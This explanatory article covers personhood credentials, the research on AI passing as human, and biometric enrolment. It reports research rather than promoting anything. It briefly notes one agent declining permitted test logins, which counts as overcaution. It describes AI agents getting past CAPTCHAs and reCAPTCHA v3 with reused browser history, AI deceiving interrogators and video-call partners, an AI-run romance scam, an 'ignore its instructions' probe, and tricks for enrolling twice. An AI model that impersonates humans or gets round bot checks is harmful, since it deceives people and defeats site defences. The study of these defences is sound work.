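# Personhood credentials: proving online that you are human without saying who you are

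## What was proposed, by whom, and for what problem

A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website or app that they are a real person it has not already counted, without revealing who they are. Suppose a discussion forum wants to give each human being one verified account and has promised its members anonymity. Asking for phone numbers wouldn't stop a determined cheat, who can collect dozens of them, and asking for photos of driving licences would end the anonymity. With a personhood credential, the newcomer's phone sends the forum a short mathematical proof that the newcomer holds a valid credential and has not yet used it there. The proof reveals nothing about the newcomer's name, age or face. If the forum later bans this member for abuse, it can refuse the same credential in future without knowing whose it is.

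*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) set out the proposal in August 2024. Steven Adler of OpenAI, Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and the Harvard Society of Fellows, and Shrey Jain of Microsoft led the paper, which has 32 authors from more than twenty organisations. The others included academics from Oxford, Berkeley and MIT, builders of digital identity software, and staff of non-profits and of the investment firm a16z crypto. Two of the MIT authors, the graduate students Nouran Soliman and Tobin South, explained the idea to a general audience in an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, on 16 August 2024.

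### Fake people, cheaper and more convincing

People have long used sockpuppets, accounts presented as belonging to people who do not exist, to fake public support for a cause, inflate a seller's reputation or lure someone on a dating site. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence or evade limits. A single sockpuppet can do harm, but most of the damage comes from using many, which the 2024 proposal mainly aims to limit.

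Adler and colleagues argue that the internet stayed usable partly because people had to write the posts and run the accounts used for this kind of deception. That labour limited the quantity and quality of the deception, and spam filters and security analysts could more or less cope with it. They expected AI to upset that balance through two trends.

The paper calls the first trend indistinguishability. AI systems could write in the voice of someone with experiences and opinions, generate faces and voices good enough for a video call, and act on websites much as people do, even solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. The other trend is scalability. The price of any given level of AI capability was falling, and open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, gave that capability to people whom no AI company could monitor. The combination matters because convincing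 fakes stay rare if each takes a day's work, and mass-produced fakes get filtered out if anybody can spot them. To show what crude methods had already achieved, the paper cites nearly 18 million comments that bots sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017, when it was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules.

One of their examples shows why they wanted to check accounts rather than content. In it, many AI-run accounts repost only what real people wrote, choosing posts that suit an agenda. A detector of AI-generated text would find nothing, but readers would be badly misled about how many people share those views.

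The authors also feared that institutions under pressure might start demanding legal identity for everything. Two Chinese government bodies had just proposed a national system for tying online activity to legal identities. The proposal therefore aims to stop one person from appearing as thousands without creating a record of what everyone does online, and these two aims are in tension.

### Roles, stages and the two requirements

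A personhood credential system involves three parties. The issuer, which could be a government, a company or an association, checks applicants and gives out credentials. The holder is the person who receives one. The service (called the "relying party" in security texts) is the website or app that asks for proof of a credential.

An applicant enrols once with an issuer, which checks that they are a person who has no credential from it yet and then issues one. In one version that Adler and colleagues sketch, a state would offer a credential to everybody who has a tax number. The holder can use the credential as often as they like, at any service that accepts that issuer, and the issuer learns nothing about this use. The credential can stay on the holder's device because the service can instead accept a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing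 anything else. Here the statement is "this person holds a valid credential" or, if the holder agrees, "this person holds a valid credential not yet used with this service".

Under the 2024 definition, a personhood credential system must meet two requirements. One is the credential limit, which means that each issuer gives each person at most one credential. This requires an effective check at enrolment for whether someone has already received one. It also requires expiry dates or periodic re-authentication, so that a stolen or sold credential does not keep working indefinitely for its new owner. The issuer only "aims" to issue one credential per person, which leaves room for errors, and a real issuer's error rate has to be measured.

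The limit also applies to each issuer separately. Someone who enrols with three issuers holds three credentials, and a service that accepts all three may count that person three times. Adler and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a single worldwide issuer would be the tightest barrier to deception but would control everyone's access to the internet. Unlimited credentials would protect privacy but would give no protection against Sybil attacks. They therefore propose a bounded number per person, small enough to prevent large-scale deception and large enough to leave people a choice of whom to trust. As a result, "one person, one account" holds strictly only where a service accepts a single issuer, or issuers that check applicants against each other's records.

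The other requirement is unlinkability, which means that nobody can trace uses of a credential at different services to one holder, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. A service-specific pseudonym makes this compatible with counting. It is a number computed from the holder's secret and the service's name, and technical papers often call it a nullifier. The number is the same on every visit to one service and different everywhere else. Our forum can therefore recognise a banned member who tries to sign up again, while a dating site that the same person uses sees an unrelated number, so the two sites can't link the accounts by comparing numbers. The issuer should also store as little as possible about who received which credential. These protections cover only the credential, and the authors acknowledge that a reused email address or a distinctive browser configuration can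 still give a person away.

The definition also does not require removing AI from the internet. One use Adler and colleagues have in mind involves AI agents, which are AI systems that act online by themselves, for example by opening accounts, posting or buying things. An agent could use a credential to show that its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, is a real person without naming them. In the MIT News interview, Soliman gave the example of someone negotiating a deal online who wants that assurance about the other side. She also stressed that services could make credentials optional.

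### Two things AI was supposed to be unable to do

Personhood credentials depend on two assumptions about AI. The first is that AI cannot pass as a person offline, which protects enrolment. As South put it, "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. The second is that AI cannot forge strong cryptography, which protects everything after enrolment.

The offline premise requires less than South's example suggests. An applicant need not meet the issuer face to face; a passport may be enough, because its holder must at some point have gone through in-person steps to get it. But if the applicant presents the passport through a webcam, the issuer is again judging images, and Adler and colleagues themselves warn that AI tools can fake a selfie with a matching licence. The protection this premise gives therefore depends heavily on how a particular issuer runs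 its enrolment.

To support the cryptographic premise, the authors cite mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that neither people nor AI systems had any known way of solving efficiently. This is good evidence by the usual standards of cryptography, but it is weaker than a proof that no efficient method exists, which nobody has.

Neither premise covers what people are willing to do. A person can enrol honestly, open a verified account and hand it to an AI system, without any AI impersonating a human offline or breaking a code. The 2024 paper gives the example of a dating-site user who lets an AI agent run a romance scam from their one verified profile. It argues that a scammer with one profile catches fewer victims than a scammer with hundreds. That seems right, but it implies that the credential is much better evidence of how many people are behind a set of accounts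 than of who, or what, is typing. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a design for a web in which a person vouches for every client, still lists the same limit and cites the 2024 paper for it.

### An idea from 1985

The cryptographer David Chaum worried that computerised record-keeping was laying the foundation for a "dossier society". In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) proposed that each person use a different pseudonym with every organisation, so that the organisations could not link the pseudonyms even if they all conspired. To prevent people from taking out several pseudonyms at the same organisation, he proposed an "is-a-person" organisation that would compare each applicant's thumbprint with those on file and give each applicant at most one signature.

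Chaum argued that the thumbprints would do little harm because the signature was a blind signature, made on a message that the signer cannot see and cannot recognise later. He compared it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. You seal a slip of paper inside, the organisation stamps the outside, and the carbon copies the stamp onto the slip. When the slip turns up later, the organisation can tell that the stamp is genuine but not which envelope the slip came from. Chaum also wrote that no such system can stop a person from obtaining something legitimately and then passing it to somebody else outside the system, which is the weakness the dating-site example exposes.

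Eight years later the programmer Hal Finney applied the scheme to online discussion, where people were arguing about whether anyone could prevent the use of multiple pseudonyms. In *Is-A-Person Credentials*, Finney (1993) proposed that an agency blindly sign one key for each person, who would sign with that key whenever they wanted to show that a real person was posting. His proposal closely resembles the 2024 definition, but its holder uses the same key everywhere, so anyone can link that person's posts across sites, though not to a name. Finney's agencies also share one database of thumbprints, which limits each person to one credential worldwide, whereas Adler and colleagues set the limit at one per issuer.

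The classic argument for having an issuer comes from John Douceur of Microsoft Research, who brought the term "Sybil attack" into computer science in 2002. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the name, which alludes to a famous case of multiple personality. *The Sybil Attack* considers a network of computers that know each other only through messages, and asks whether they can tell that two identities belong to two different machines. One approach is to make every identity prove that it has its own resources, such as by solving a hard puzzle. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then present ten identities, and unless everybody takes the test at the same moment, it can reuse one machine to present as many as it likes. Letting members vouch for newcomers also fails, because if the word of q members is enough for admission, q colluding members can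 admit any number of fakes. Douceur concluded that without a central trusted authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large system could meet.

His proofs concern machines that exchange messages, but people can also meet in person, and the computer scientist Bryan Ford built on that. In *Sybil Parties*, Ford (2006) imagined a day each year on which anyone could go to a local gathering and get one anonymous account without showing identification. Each person would have a finger or some other obvious spot marked with indelible ink. Like Chaum's thumbprint file, the ink would stop people from registering twice, but it would not require storing anyone's prints. People could use the yearly account to open one account at each online service, and the services could not tell which accounts belonged to the same person. But Ford's privacy guarantee was weaker than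 the one in the 2024 definition, because users had to trust the server that held their yearly account to keep the connections secret.

In the published version, *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (2008), Ford and Strauss called the events pseudonym parties and stated the argument most sharply. They wrote that online abuse goes unpunished mostly because identities are disposable, though anonymity gets the blame. A banned user simply opens another account. If pseudonyms were hard to replace, people could be both anonymous and accountable. Adler and colleagues say their credentials "largely coincide" with these accountable pseudonyms.

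The name "proof of personhood" comes from work on cryptocurrency. Most blockchains allocate influence by computing power ("proof of work") or money held ("proof of stake"), and both methods tend to concentrate it. In *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017), Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, including Ford, proposed tying virtual identities to physical people instead, and designed a currency called PoPCoin on that basis. The term now covers schemes, mostly from blockchain projects, that give each human one identity. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) developed pseudonym parties further as a basis for online voting and deliberation, where the system must also protect participants from surveillance, coercion and bribery.

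### What the 2024 paper added

Adler and colleagues present the personhood credential as a type of anonymous credential, closely related to proof of personhood. They do not claim to have invented it, and say the novelty lies in the "scale and urgency" of the problems it could now address. They chose a new term because proof-of-personhood projects often have narrower purposes, such as distributing a currency or votes, and often aim for one identity per person worldwide, sometimes using biometrics. Their 2024 definition does not require biometrics or global reach.

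They mostly contributed a framework. They reduced the idea to two requirements that very different issuers could meet, and argued for having several issuers, each limiting how many credentials a person can get. They also extended the scheme to AI agents and described possible problems with access, free expression, concentrated power and security. They urged governments to fund pilots, perhaps building on existing driving licences and passports, and to encourage services to accept a credential instead of an identity check wherever legal identity isn't strictly needed.

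The co-authors did not build or recommend a system. They disagreed about whether enrolment should rely on government documents, people vouching for one another or biometrics, and about whether an ideal system should be open to the whole world or limited to one region. The paper states that it does not endorse any scheme, including World ID, a proof-of-personhood project whose main developer was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The co-authors left it to others to judge whether any proof-of-personhood system then running met the two requirements.

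## Why tests of behaviour no longer separate people from machines

Most online services still decide whether a visitor is human by watching behaviour or by asking for something such as a solved puzzle, a payment or a code from a text message. Adler and colleagues argued in 2024 that these defences often fail against capable AI, shut out legitimate users or compromise their privacy. By late 2026 researchers had run enough experiments on conversation and puzzles to check that claim. The claim still rests mainly on argument for payments, phone numbers and watermarks.

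### Conversation

Alan Turing described a test in 1950 in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, and must decide which is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, which gave 1,023 usable games.

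Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, far more often than they picked the real person it was paired with. The model was instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When it was instructed only to convince the interrogator that it was human, its score fell to 36%. Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, scored 56% with the same persona. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

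Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted fifteen. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired, and won 59% of its games. People who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably better judges. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few people tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

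People did somewhat better in an easier format, a game cited in *Who are you?* (2026) in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner. They guessed correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot. That is better than chance, but a forum that screened newcomers this way would still admit four out of ten bots. Jones and Bergen did not test experts, or judges with money at stake, and either group might do better, but few services could afford to give every newcomer a fifteen-minute interview with an expert. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advised that people meeting strangers online "should be much less confident that they know they're talking to a human".

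Seeing someone on a live video call used to be enough to establish that they were human. On 1 October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced Griffin, a model that sees, hears, speaks and moves in a live video call. Tavus put people on a one-minute call without telling them what they were talking to, and reported that 48% believed it was a real person. *新AI模型Griffin-Lite在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that this was 26 of 54 people, who talked to a version called Griffin-Lite. The company's previous system had fooled 2.4% under the same procedure.

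Tavus calls this the first time a machine has passed a face-to-face Turing test, which overstates the result. With 54 people, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 35% and 61%. Each participant also judged only one caller, and Jones and Bergen point out that people in this format can go wrong by taking everyone for human, whereas their own interrogators knew that exactly one witness was a machine. Tavus was also testing its own product. Even so, the jump from 2.4% to 48% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it undermines the advice to get a suspicious contact on camera.

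Tavus lets only a few trusted testers use its model because it is so easy to mistake for a person, and the company is building in a compulsory disclosure that the model is an AI. In *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus, 2026), Anil Seth could not think of one legitimate situation that would justify an avatar people can't tell from a person. A disclosure built into Tavus's model would not affect a scammer who uses somebody else's.

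### Puzzles

The familiar kind of CAPTCHA, Google's reCAPTCHA v2, shows visitors a grid of photographs and asks them to click every square containing, say, a bus. This tests image recognition, which machines now do well. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that attackers were already solving about 71% of these grids in 2016. In 2024, Plesner and colleagues trained an image recogniser on 14,000 pictures of 13 kinds of object, and it solved the classification puzzles almost perfectly.

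The 2024 recogniser failed completely on objects outside its training, so Google could still block it by adding new ones, such as boats or tractors, until attackers collected pictures of them. Salman and Bicakci built a solver that gets around this defence. A small, fast recogniser handles familiar images and passes any it can't classify confidently to a slower general model that can interpret both pictures and text. The general model's answers then become training data for the small one, which usually learns a new kind of object after one or two puzzles. Together, the two models were 85.4% accurate across 16 kinds of object.

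They also tested a defender who alters the images to confuse the small recogniser. This cut the recogniser's accuracy from 83% to zero. The general model could still read the altered images, and retraining the recogniser on the general model's answers brought its accuracy back to 65%. In a simulated year in which the defender devised a new alteration every month, the solver recovered each time. A real operator has other options, such as blocking the attacker's accounts, so the simulation shows only that altering the images delays the solver briefly.

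Some providers have moved to puzzles that need reasoning as well as sight, such as "click on the object directly below the letter T". These held up better at first, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, working alone, solved only 31% of them. *VIPER Strike* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the job into steps. One program lists every object in the picture with its colour, shape and position, another works out which ones the question mentions, and a language model then chooses where to click. On puzzles from six providers, including Tencent, the system solved up to 93.2%, close to what people manage on several of the puzzle sets. Rewording the questions with synonyms and indirect phrases lowered its success, but people have to understand the reworded questions too. *Clear Human Web* notes that the puzzles have meanwhile become harder for people.

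### Browser and behaviour analysis

Many sites have stopped showing puzzles to most visitors. Instead, software in the page calculates a risk score from the browser, the history attached to it and the way the visitor moves and types. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, found one of four major bot-detection services on 35,786 popular sites. Two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows a puzzle.

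The researchers built their own login pages, put a different defence on each and attacked them in two ways. They first hired seven commercial solver services, which take a challenge from a customer's program and send back proof that it has been passed, sometimes using paid human workers. All seven got through reCAPTCHA v2 in every one of their 100 trials. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha, a rival puzzle, and on its hard setting one succeeded every time and the other in 58% of trials. reCAPTCHA v3 uses a score that depends on browsing history, and a solution made on somebody else's computer carries little of that history. The services' success rate against it averaged 23%, and the best reached 63%.

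AI agents work differently because they control the browser themselves. Ousat and colleagues tested six of them as sold, with 20 attempts at each defence. One agent declined to attempt the logins on safety grounds, another failed every time, and reCAPTCHA v3 stopped most of the rest. The team then gave the signals that these defences associate with an ordinary, established user to agents whose code they could inspect. Agents that reCAPTCHA v3 had rejected in all 20 attempts now got in at least 18 times out of 20, and the few failures occurred because the agents made mistakes with the form. Changing the language model affected how often an agent completed the task but not whether the defence accepted it.

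This matters more than another broken puzzle because it shows that, at least on these test pages, reCAPTCHA v3 was detecting a browser with a trustworthy-looking history. Honest users build one without trying, which makes the check convenient for them, but an attacker can also acquire one and reuse it. Requiring a higher score wouldn't solve the problem, since the agents already scored as well as genuine users. Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a particular physical device so that attackers can't transfer it. That would help, although a certificate from a phone's manufacturer shows only that the phone is genuine.

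### Payments, phone numbers and identity photographs

There is less evidence about the remaining defences. Adler and colleagues judged all of them inadequate in 2024, but without measured failure rates like those for CAPTCHAs.

Charging a fee or checking a payment card doesn't prove that a human is running the account, because an AI agent can enter card details supplied by the person or organisation it works for. Fees deter people who need thousands of accounts and earn almost nothing from each, but a fee high enough to stop a well-funded influence campaign would also keep out many ordinary users. Paying by card usually requires users to give their names.

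A code sent by text message shows that the user controls a phone number. *Clear Human Web* objects that such a signal costs an attacker the same as it costs a user. An attacker needs many numbers and an honest user needs only one, so the check offers some protection, but that protection depends on the price of numbers, not on whether the user is human. Email addresses are even weaker because most are free.

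In a selfie check, the applicant photographs an identity document and then their own face, sometimes on live video, and the service compares the two. Given the risk of faked selfies, Adler and colleagues urged institutions to reconsider their confidence in these checks unless something else backs them up. The tools for faking have improved since. Tavus says its current rendering model can animate a new face in real time from a single picture, and an identity document contains one. But fooling a casual caller for a minute is easier than fooling identity-checking software, which can look for signs of a live face or read the chip in a passport, so Griffin's 48% doesn't measure how often selfie checks fail. Even a perfect selfie check would require the forum's members to give up their anonymity.

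### Detecting AI-made text and images

Another approach is to inspect the content rather than the account. With watermarking, an AI developer hides a statistical pattern in everything its model produces for a detector to find. This can work well for models whose developers cooperate, but anyone running an open-weights model can leave the watermark out. Provenance metadata is a signed record of where a file came from, but a screenshot discards it, so a missing record proves nothing. Other detectors look for habits typical of machine writing. They become less reliable as models get better at sounding like particular people, and a false alarm means wrongly labelling a human as a bot.

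Human readers can't reliably spot machine-written text either. *Clear Human Web* cites an experiment in which 4,600 participants could not detect self-descriptions written by a language model. It also cites an estimate that AI had generated or helped to write roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Such an estimate can be roughly right even if a fair number of pages are misclassified, but a decision to ban someone depends on classifying that person correctly.

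So many real people now use AI to write that AI text on an account is poor evidence that the account is fake. Human-written text is also poor evidence that a person runs the account, as the earlier example of AI-run accounts that repost only human writing showed.

### How much traffic is automated

According to figures collected in *Clear Human Web*, automated traffic made up more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025. On Cloudflare's network, which delivers and protects many websites, humans made 47% of requests for web pages as of December 2025. Bots other than AI crawlers made 44%, leaving about 9% for the crawlers that gather pages for AI companies.

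These numbers come from companies that sell protection against bots and mostly see their own customers' traffic. The companies also rely on the kinds of detector discussed above, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as human. Automated traffic isn't necessarily deceptive, since it includes search engines, services that check whether a site is up, and agents that book tickets for their owners. Ousat and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 57% of the bots observed over seven months were plainly malicious, which leaves a large share that were not. A more relevant figure for the problem that personhood credentials address is Meta's own estimate, also quoted in *Clear Human Web*, that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones.

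### What the defenders can still claim

People who run these systems have a good answer to much of this, which is that they never promised an unbeatable test. According to Ousat and colleagues, a CAPTCHA's security lies in making automated access cost more than it is worth, so a CAPTCHA can be useful even if machines can solve it.

The best recent evidence on their side comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". They had eight AI models work through ten kinds of interactive puzzle on simulated web pages. They then cluttered the pages with distractions, made some of the puzzles harder and, in the toughest condition, accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with someone actually solving the puzzle. These are the average success rates of the three strongest models:

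| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Clicks and drags checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

The last column is striking because Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of the same kinds of puzzle when only the answer counted. It could mostly find the right answer, but the way it worked showed that it was a machine. Some designers hope to widen this gap. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes 27 new puzzle formats meant to be very easy for people to solve by intuition but laborious for agents, which tend to over-plan.

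The gap narrowed within months. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, October 2026), from a team that shares several members with the HLL group, presents control software that tracks what an agent has established about a puzzle and stops it from repeating a rejected move. On puzzles from the HLL collection, with clicks and drags checked, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 77% of the time with this software and 42% with an older control program. The newer GPT-5.5 succeeded 80% of the time with the new software and 67% with the older program. The two studies used different samples of puzzles, so the 45% in the table and the 77% here are not strictly comparable. But the October study tested both control programs with the same models, and its results suggest that much of the weakness lay in the control software, which is easy to replace.

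A program that fails can also try again. If it passes 45% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Sites can limit attempts, but people fail these puzzles too, so a strict limit locks some people out.

Whether the cost of solving puzzles deters an attacker depends on the attacker. General-purpose AI is still a fairly expensive way to solve them. Salman and Bicakci put one earlier solver built on GPT-4o at $2.40 per hundred puzzles, and in the October study a GPT-5.5 run took nearly two minutes on average. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message can't afford that. But the commercial services that Ousat and colleagues tested charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand. At the top price, solving one puzzle for each of the nearly 18 million fake comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 would have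 cost about $90,000, which is not much for an organised campaign to influence a national regulation. Ousat and colleagues also found that once an attacker has a browser that reCAPTCHA v3 trusts, the defence adds no measurable cost to each further attempt.

Criminals seem to find CAPTCHA-solving services worth paying for. Ousat and colleagues cite an industry report on 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk. In that report, 85% of the organisations the groups targeted had bot detection, and 65% of the attacks used solving services together with connections routed through ordinary homes.

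These checks are still useful to a site as a cheap first filter. They stop crude programs, and those that track a visitor's movements can make better agents slower and more expensive to run. But a pass is now weak evidence that a person is present, and it was never evidence of how many people are present. Someone who solves every puzzle honestly can still open a hundred accounts, and better puzzles won't reveal that the accounts all belong to one person.

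## Enrolment: checking that an applicant is a person and is new

An issuer of personhood credentials tests each person once, or once per renewal, so it can use a slower and more expensive check than a website that repeatedly tests its visitors with puzzles. The issuer has to establish that the applicant is a human being and that this person does not already hold one of its credentials.

A clerk who meets an applicant in person can see at a glance whether the applicant is human. Checking whether the applicant is new is harder, because the issuer has to compare them with everyone who came before. It must keep some information from each applicant, or it could not tell one person applying a hundred times from a hundred people. Whatever it keeps is a risk to privacy. With biometrics, the comparison also goes wrong more often as more people enrol.

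Adler and colleagues list three ways to recognise a returning applicant: identity documents, biometrics and vouching by acquaintances. They mention pseudonym parties, events that everybody attends at the same moment, only as a way to start a network of vouchers, but these events can also be enough on their own.

### Identity documents

The cheapest approach is to rely on identity numbers that a government has already assigned. The applicant presents a numbered document, such as a passport or a tax card. The issuer checks that the document is genuine and that its number isn't on the list of used numbers, then adds the number to the list and issues a credential. As Adler and colleagues point out, the issuer can mark a number as used without recording which credential its owner received. A leaked list would then show who had enrolled but not what they did afterwards.

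Reading a passport's chip allows a much stronger check than photographing the page. The chip holds the owner's name, date of birth and portrait, and a digital signature from the issuing state. A phone held against the passport reads the chip, and software checks the signature against that state's public key. Image generators don't help forge the signature. Because passports follow a United Nations standard, one procedure covers many countries. Many American identity cards lack such a chip, so their holders often have to send a photo or video instead.

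The signature shows that the data are genuine, but not that the person holding the passport is its owner. The issuer still has to compare the applicant's face with the portrait on the chip, and that comparison is as weak as any other selfie check when it is done over a webcam.

A document number identifies a document rather than a person. Someone with two nationalities can have two passports, and a renewed passport normally has a new number. A tax number works better because it usually lasts for life, though Adler and colleagues expect some unusual cases to need a further check. They also point out that a credential backed by a passport is stronger evidence of a distinct person than one backed by a library card, because it is harder to get many passports.

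Some designs avoid keeping a readable list of numbers. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) scrambles them using a secret key split among several servers. A public formula would not be enough, since a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer can try them all. The applicant's computer proves in zero knowledge that it holds a validly signed identifier, and the servers jointly apply the key to a disguised version of that identifier. The same identifier always produces the same result, so a public registry can refuse a repeat without anyone publishing the identifier. Building the proof took about 65 seconds on a desktop computer, which is tolerable for something people do once.

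The guarantee holds only if all the participating issuers coordinate a numbering system that gives each person one identifier that never changes. Cryptography can't correct for a system that gives some people two numbers. Governments are the most likely source of these numbers, and an authority that knows everybody's number can probe the registry to find out who has enrolled.

### World's iris scan

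A biometric check compares bodies directly, so it does not depend on how states number their citizens. The best-known example is World, the project behind World ID. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of the project's older white paper, describes how World's system converts a scan of an eye into data that a computer can compare.

The applicant looks into the Orb, a purpose-built camera that photographs both irises. A liveness check tests whether a real eye is in front of the lens. Software flattens each ring-shaped iris into a rectangle and applies filters that respond to texture of a particular size and direction. At each point, the software keeps only the phase of the response, which records where the light and dark bands fall rather than how strong they are, so a dim or blurred picture gives almost the same result as a good one. Each phase becomes two bits, and the bits together make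 up an iris code.

The software compares two codes by calculating the share of bits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Two scans of the same eye differ in far fewer, so the software treats two codes as a match if the share is below a chosen threshold.

All these codes have to stay on file, because a person whose code was deleted could enrol again. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), the paper behind World's private search, describes the simplest arrangement, a database of codes on a central server. Anyone who broke into that server would obtain a record of physical features that people can't change. World instead splits each code into shares that look random on their own and gives them to separate operators, who search the collection together without any of them seeing a whole code. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance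 Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists universities in Germany and South Korea and a centre at Berkeley among the participants.

The 2025 version of the search outputs only "match" or "no match" and makes 50 million comparisons a second, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. At that speed, checking both of a newcomer's eyes against 18 million people would take less than a second. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *BioBind* that the published protocol assumes the operators follow the procedure and most of them do not conspire, so although the split database is much safer than a single server, its safety still depends on who the operators are.

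### How errors grow with the number of people

A biometric search can produce a false match, which turns away an honest newcomer whose code happens to resemble someone else's. It can also miss a returning person and let them in again because their new scan doesn't resemble the old one closely enough.

Suppose N people have enrolled and each comparison between two different people has a probability f of producing a false match. A newcomer matches nobody with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of a wrongful rejection is 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about N times f when that chance is small. For illustration, if 18 million people have enrolled and f is one in a billion, about 1.8% of newcomers would be wrongly rejected. If f is one in a trillion, about 0.002% would be.

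By the time 18 million people have enrolled, the system will have wrongly rejected a total of roughly N²f/2 applicants, which is about 162,000 at the higher rate and 162 at the lower one.

A larger database doesn't make the system more likely to miss a returning person, because that person has only their own earlier record to match. So a growing database mostly harms honest applicants, who are more likely to be mistaken for someone already enrolled. The operator can reduce that risk by requiring a closer match, but then more returning people get through.

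This arithmetic rules out using faces for a large database. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the iris code, takes one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good benchmark for face recognition. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman (2023) calculates that at that rate, a false match between some pair is about as likely as not in a group of just 38 people. A newcomer to a database of 18 million would falsely match about 18,000 people.

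Irises do far better because their texture is more random. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared iris images from two groups of people who lived far apart, so that nobody could be in both. In 1.2 trillion comparisons, codes from different eyes differed in no more than 28% of their bits about once in every 40 billion. Daugman's theory had predicted once in 92 billion, which was off by a factor of about two, but it was more accurate at most looser thresholds.

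Those figures are for one eye. A system that scans both eyes can accept a match on either one, which catches more returning people, or require both to match, which wrongly rejects fewer newcomers. WorldDAO reports that the either-eye rule stops working after a few million users. At the time of the white paper, the project said its performance was close to an earlier result of Daugman's, which had a false-match rate of 1.1 in ten million for one eye. At that rate, with 18 million people enrolled, the either-eye rule would wrongly reject about 98% of newcomers. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the both-eyes rule squares the false-match rate, and almost no newcomers would be wrongly rejected.

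The table shows the formula's results for these rates and for one from a separate NIST test, all for a database of 18 million people.

| Basis of the rate | False matches per comparison | Newcomers wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| One eye, up to 30% of bits differing, measured | 1 in 2 billion | 0.9% |
| One eye, up to 28% of bits differing, measured | 1 in 40 billion | 0.05% |
| Both eyes, one program in a US government test, derived from a measured rate | 1 in 500 million | 3.5% |
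| Both eyes, from the rate in World's white paper, calculated | about 1 in 80 trillion | 0.00002% |
| Both eyes, up to 29% of bits differing, calculated by Daugman | 1 in 10^20 | practically none |

The third row reflects a choice of threshold, which is why it looks bad beside the last two. NIST searched a database of 500,000 people with one company's program and set the threshold so that 0.1% of newcomers matched somebody by accident. At that setting, the program missed 0.61% of people who were in the database. When NIST allowed 1% of newcomers to match by accident, the program missed 0.51%. Making false matches ten times rarer therefore increased misses by only 0.1 percentage points, and a larger system could tighten the threshold further. The two calculated rates at the bottom are less certain, because nobody has made close to 10^20 comparisons and the rates depend on the two eyes failing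 independently.

Most misses seem to come from bad pictures. In NIST's *IREX 10*, the continuing programme that includes that test, leaving out the 1% of searches with the worst images cut misses by almost 20%. Those images were probably bad because people blinked, moved or looked away. A purpose-built camera can prompt an honest person to try again. But someone trying to enrol twice wants to be missed, and under the both-eyes rule needs to spoil the scan of only one eye.

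Wang and colleagues found that people who deliberately changed their appearance escaped detection by face matching in 1.8% of attempts to enrol again. If attempts were independent, someone allowed fifty of them would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, so the station has to limit attempts by a person it hasn't yet identified. Wang and colleagues rely on staff to do this. Irises are harder to disguise than faces, so the 1.8% figure may not apply to the Orb.

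Even so, relying on missed duplicates is a poor way to build up a large number of accounts. At a miss rate of 0.61%, an organiser who sent a thousand people back for a second scan would gain about six credentials. The same organiser could instead keep the thousand credentials that the issuer correctly gave those people on their first visit.

Cheats may also exploit the steps around the search. Wang and colleagues describe one attack in which a person opens two enrolment sessions at nearly the same time. Neither search finds a match because neither record is in the database yet, so the person gets two credentials. In another attack, a person submits a genuine scan for the search and a blank one for storage, so later searches have no usable record to match. Their protocol ties the search, the stored record and the credential to a single scan, and cancels a session if the database has changed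 since the search. Their prototype blocked the attacks they tried, though it used face data and a simulated committee of operators. They found nothing in World's published protocol that established protection against the double session, but they did not audit the running system.

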